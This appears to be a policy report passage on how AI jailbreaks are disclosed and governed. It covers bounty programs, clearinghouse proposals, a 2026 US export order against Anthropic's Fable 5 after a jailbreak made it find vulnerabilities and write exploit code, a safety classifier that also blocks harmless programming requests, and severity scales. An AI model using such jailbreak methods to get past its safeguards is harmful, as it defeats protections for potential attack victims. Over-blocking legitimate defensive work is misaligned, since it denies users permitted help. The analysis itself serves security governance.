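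Other organizations buy jailbreaks or reward people for finding them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks of models from leading AI companies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty program called 0DIN that accepts reports of flaws in any company's model.

0DIN also sells access to the reports it collects. In *Public Disclosures*, 0DIN lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and promises paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that AI companies use to fix vulnerabilities. A bank that runs several chatbots could use this access to test its defenses long before the public learns of a jailbreak.

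0DIN pays researchers for findings that Google and many others exclude from their own programs. But its reports are worth less to customers once they are published, so it has a commercial reason to publish late. Each new customer also makes a leak more likely. Because access depends on payment, a small company or charity with a vulnerable chatbot may have to wait while richer organizations prepare.

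### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Researchers have proposed an independent Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive jailbreaks and send standard reports of them to developers, the sites that host models, app makers, and government agencies. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel (2025), summarizes the plan, which has 34 authors. For sensitive flaws, the center would set a publication date and consider requests for more time.

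Under the plan, companies would also offer safe harbor and pay for reports of a wider range of flaws. Reports of harmful answers would include how often a model gives them when given the relevant prompts. That would help with the problem Google described, because staff would know whether to expect a failure on every attempt or once in a hundred.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse mainly for jailbreaks. It would check who submitters are, grade every jailbreak on the same scale and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help submitters publish, pay them a bounty and release figures on how quickly each company fixed problems.

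They also suggest changes that companies could make immediately. NDAs could protect prompts and harmful answers but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. Researchers could also be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Companies could publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. These changes would solve several of the biologist's problems without a new institution, though someone would still have to contact each company.

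### Who would pay, and who would hold the jailbreaks

Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, the participating AI companies would fund the bounties. Someone would also have to pay staff to check reports, which could cost a lot. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how technology companies are struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written reports. The same problem led the Internet Bug Bounty to pause submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

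Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a month and a specialist needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 2,000 hours a month and require about 13 full-time specialists, even if only a few reports were real. If software first tried each jailbreak on the model and rejected 90% of the reports, one or two specialists could check the rest. But the clearinghouse would then need permission to attack every company's models, so it would depend on the companies for access as well as money. Public funding would make it easier to publish unflattering results about the companies.

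A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. FLARE-AI avoids creating one by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse could hardly verify a jailbreak or compare it with earlier ones without seeing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to host shared data for training safety classifiers, which would make the collection larger and more useful to a thief.

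The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting each prompt after the affected companies confirm they have it, and keeping only a general description and a severity grade. Deletion would make it harder to recognize duplicates or check later whether a fix still works, but it is probably worthwhile for jailbreaks that reveal how to make weapons. It would be less important for a jailbreak that helps with telephone scams, if the affected companies have already blocked it. Prompts that work on open-weight models would need protection for much longer.

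### Why companies would join

An AI company that joined would hear about jailbreaks people had found in its competitors' models, and researchers would have less reason to post their findings on social media. The company would also give up some control over its reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies may prefer not to have a written record of a danger, because victims could later use it in court as evidence of negligence. They cite OpenAI's early support for a bill to limit AI companies' liability, though OpenAI later moderated that support. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report to avoid it.

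If the clearinghouse warned every affected company, those that paid nothing would get the same warnings as those that funded it. But warning only members would leave people who use other companies' models exposed. A reasonable compromise would be to charge for membership but send urgent warnings to all affected companies. Members could still receive extras such as the shared training data.

Governments could make joining more attractive. Anthropic opened its program for Fable 5 only after the US government intervened, and Carnegie Mellon University notes that recent federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. A clearinghouse could also pressure companies to fix jailbreaks. As CERT/CC did with software flaws, it could announce after a deadline that a company's model had an unrepaired universal jailbreak, without releasing the prompt.

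## The US export order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its AI models, after officials heard that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut down both models worldwide. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. The order lasted 18 days and led Anthropic and a Washington think tank to propose ways of measuring how serious a jailbreak is.

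### From the release to the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations Anthropic's strongest models to help them secure software.

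Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a prompting method that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other companies.

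After a series of tense calls on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed a license before it let anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the department treated their access as a deemed export. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

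Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter granting this access, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic from the license requirement. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

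### Whether Anthropic refused to act

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly described it. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking went further, claiming that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

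A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, officials gave no sign that they considered the model a national security threat before they demanded action, and then allowed only 90 minutes. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

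Nobody has published a record of the calls. Anthropic may have been willing to work on the flaw but not to take the model offline meanwhile, which would fit most of both accounts. Its public position was that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The claim that Anthropic would not do anything at all depends on an unnamed source on the government's side.

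Anthropic had very little time. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about 24 hours of efforts to persuade the company. Google's Project Zero gives software makers seven days to fix a flaw, even when attackers are already using it, and nobody has reported an attack that used this jailbreak.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it does not explain why the department also restricted Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. The administration had threatened export controls over this suspected access a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had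 promptly cut off the organization concerned, a telecommunications firm.

Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether officials were acting on objective security concerns, while a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order. Because the order had several possible motives, it is a poor guide to how the government would treat a similar jailbreak in another company's model.

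### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work that the company had been blocking as a precaution.

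Anthropic had an interest in this result, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several manual steps. She considered the successful prompts ordinary defensive requests, not a real bypass.

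This is good evidence that the paper's results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same prompting could have achieved on harder problems. A test on known and planted flaws cannot show whether a model can find flaws that no other model can, which is the ability Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to restrict. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but few outsiders could check. In mid-June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic's June 12 statement also mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the demonstration code that the company acknowledged on June 30.

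Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter in which dozens of security professionals asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Cybersecurity Dive reports. These arguments are somewhat in tension, because if other models were almost as good, defenders could have switched to them without losing much. The signatories also rated the models less highly than Anthropic did. Their better argument was that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review.

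The US government treated other jailbreaks differently. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet the model stayed on sale. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Fable 5's underlying model was stronger, which could justify stricter treatment, but only if the jailbreak gave people access to that extra strength.

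### The repair

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report, and it blocks over 99% of attempts. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 can also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so for those examples the classifier mostly changed which model gives the answer. The classifier would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

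The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the classifier's benefit. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse at defense, because defenders need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticized "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

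Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when another part of the same department issued the order, though they gave this opinion afterward. Their opinion also concerned the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong even if one technique gets past them.

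### Restricting the model instead of the technique

Lutnick's order applied to two models but did not stop Amazon's researchers from sharing the jailbreak, and Moussouris described their method on her company's website while Fable 5 was still offline. The encryption rules of the 1990s, by contrast, restricted the code that people wanted to publish.

An advantage of restricting the model was that nobody could use the jailbreak against Fable 5 while it was offline, even if they knew the prompt, so the government did not have to censor anyone or trace copies. Commerce could not have restricted an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 in this way.

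Everyone lost access to the model, including people who had never heard of the jailbreak. In the meantime, attackers could still use other models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a less powerful Claude model in a demonstration to take over a computer with ransomware.

Nationality was also a poor test of which users were dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers from the model that needed fixing. Lutnick corrected the second problem for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

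The episode may affect how people handle future jailbreaks. A company might now be able to get a competitor's model taken off the market by reporting a minor flaw to officials. A researcher who only wants the flaw repaired might decide not to tell the government. There is no evidence yet that either has happened, but one Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched".

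### Whether export law covered the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter cited two legal provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country, and he did not specify a military-intelligence use. The second provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better, but the government still had to show that letting someone use a model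 counts as exporting it.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control:

1. The model's parameters. These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers and its partners', and ordinary users never receive them. Controlling only the parameters would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.
2. The model's answers. An answer that contains information necessary to develop a hacking tool might count as controlled technology. But the letter named the models and did not identify any answers or tools.
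3. Access to the running model. This is what the order restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis of the three.

Access is a deemed export only if it counts as a "release" of technology. The Harvard Law Review reports that BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and that BIS classifies cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a foreign company can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of this. But BIS also excludes compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make compiled software a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

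The House of Representatives apparently also doubted that existing law covered foreigners' remote use of American technology, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to such use. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had also rescinded a rule that would have added the parameters of advanced models to its control list.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, a day before the letter's text became public. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that President Trump's June 2 executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models and that Lutnick's letter in effect imposed it on two of them.

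The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on free-speech grounds and cited its encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. Those cases involved people who wanted to publish their own code, so they are less helpful to customers who want to use a company's service. The Ninth Circuit's criticism of the licensing procedure applies more directly, since Lutnick's letter set no clear standard for granting or refusing a license. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it. The court may therefore never have to decide whether access is an export, much as the larger panel never decided Bernstein's case.

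In its statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. The two sides had argued for more than two weeks about whether a jailbreak was dangerous without an agreed way to measure it. The scale uses four axes:

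| Axis | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it took months of expert work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

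The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however widely known or easy to use it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the weakness soon, the weakness becomes worse in combination with another one, or the model revealed something exceptionally dangerous, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

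Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, the logging flaw of December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the assessors would have gone on to score the other three axes and add up the results. If someone did the same today, the capability gain would be zero and the result would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

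The example also shows how the minimum works. Assessors cannot argue a score down once they have calculated it, but a later assessment can produce a lower score if the available tools have improved.

Publishing a jailbreak can immediately raise its score. A jailbreak that a researcher spends months finding and reports confidentially scores zero for discoverability. If the researcher then posts the technique online, the jailbreak gets the full discoverability score, and the higher total may move it up a level. Ease of weaponization stays the same, because assessors score it as if the attacker already had the technique. Publication can reduce the capability gain later if what the jailbreak revealed ends up in ordinary security tools, as Log4Shell did.

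Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It is less suitable for judging total danger, because the baseline rises as each new model becomes widely available. A jailbreak that would once have been rated critical can then score zero, even though more people than ever can carry out the attack.

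The scale alone would not have settled the dispute in June. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If the jailbreak provided a working cyber weapon, as Sacks suggested, the capability gain was high. Both sides would have had to agree on who should compare Fable 5 with other models and which tasks to use. The rule against lowering a score doesn't help here, because a company that scores the capability gain as zero never calculates a total.

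The scale also covers only cyberattacks. It would not cover a jailbreak that gets the bank's chatbot to write a telephone scam, or one that reveals how to make a pathogen.

### The Center for a New American Security's plan

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal also has four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's.

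| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it work in long conversations and for AI agents? | No separate axis | Depth |

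A jailbreak that keeps an AI agent working through a whole attack is more useful to an attacker than one that produces a single forbidden answer. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

CNAS's diffusion axis is also more useful than Anthropic's discoverability score to a researcher deciding what to publish. CNAS rates a jailbreak as less available if the researcher explains the method but withholds the working prompts, while Anthropic gives any public technique the full score. But CNAS does not explain how to combine its four axes into one grade.

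The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do the grading through a permanent process. They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. They would also meet model makers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The government could then match its response to the danger, from asking for a repair to requiring users to verify their identity or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. It could also help likely victims strengthen their systems.

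Testing a jailbreak on other models first is the most valuable part of this plan, because it would have addressed the main factual dispute before anyone lost access. CAISI is also more independent of Anthropic than Anthropic's own graders, though it belongs to the department that issued the order. CNAS acknowledges that the process would only inform the government's decisions, so officials could still ignore the results.

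CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA "authorize public disclosure". This is unobjectionable if it means only that the agencies decide when to release their own findings. But if researchers needed permission to publish jailbreaks they had found, the rule would be a compulsory version of the review the NSA offered cryptographers in the 1980s, and it would face the constitutional objections that Justice Department lawyers raised in 1978.

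### Gold Eagle and other changes since June

The government is not known to have adopted CNAS's process. Anthropic has opened its HackerOne program and promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These are voluntary commitments by one company, and Anthropic published the severity scale as a draft.

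The main new institution is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for it on June 2, ten days before the order against Fable 5, so it was not a response to the jailbreak. According to Inside Privacy, Trump gave the task to the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with security officials including the director of the NSA. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities and deciding which were most urgent.

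Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

In August, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency introduced a reporting tool for Gold Eagle, which is designed to identify duplicate reports and help check whether flaws are real (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

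Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, including those that AI models find. If Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to discover a new flaw in a bank's software, they could have reported it to Gold Eagle. Nothing in the White House's announcement suggests that Gold Eagle would also handle the jailbreak they used to find the flaw. Anthropic has promised to take part in Gold Eagle. It has separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but Anthropic decides which ones are significant.
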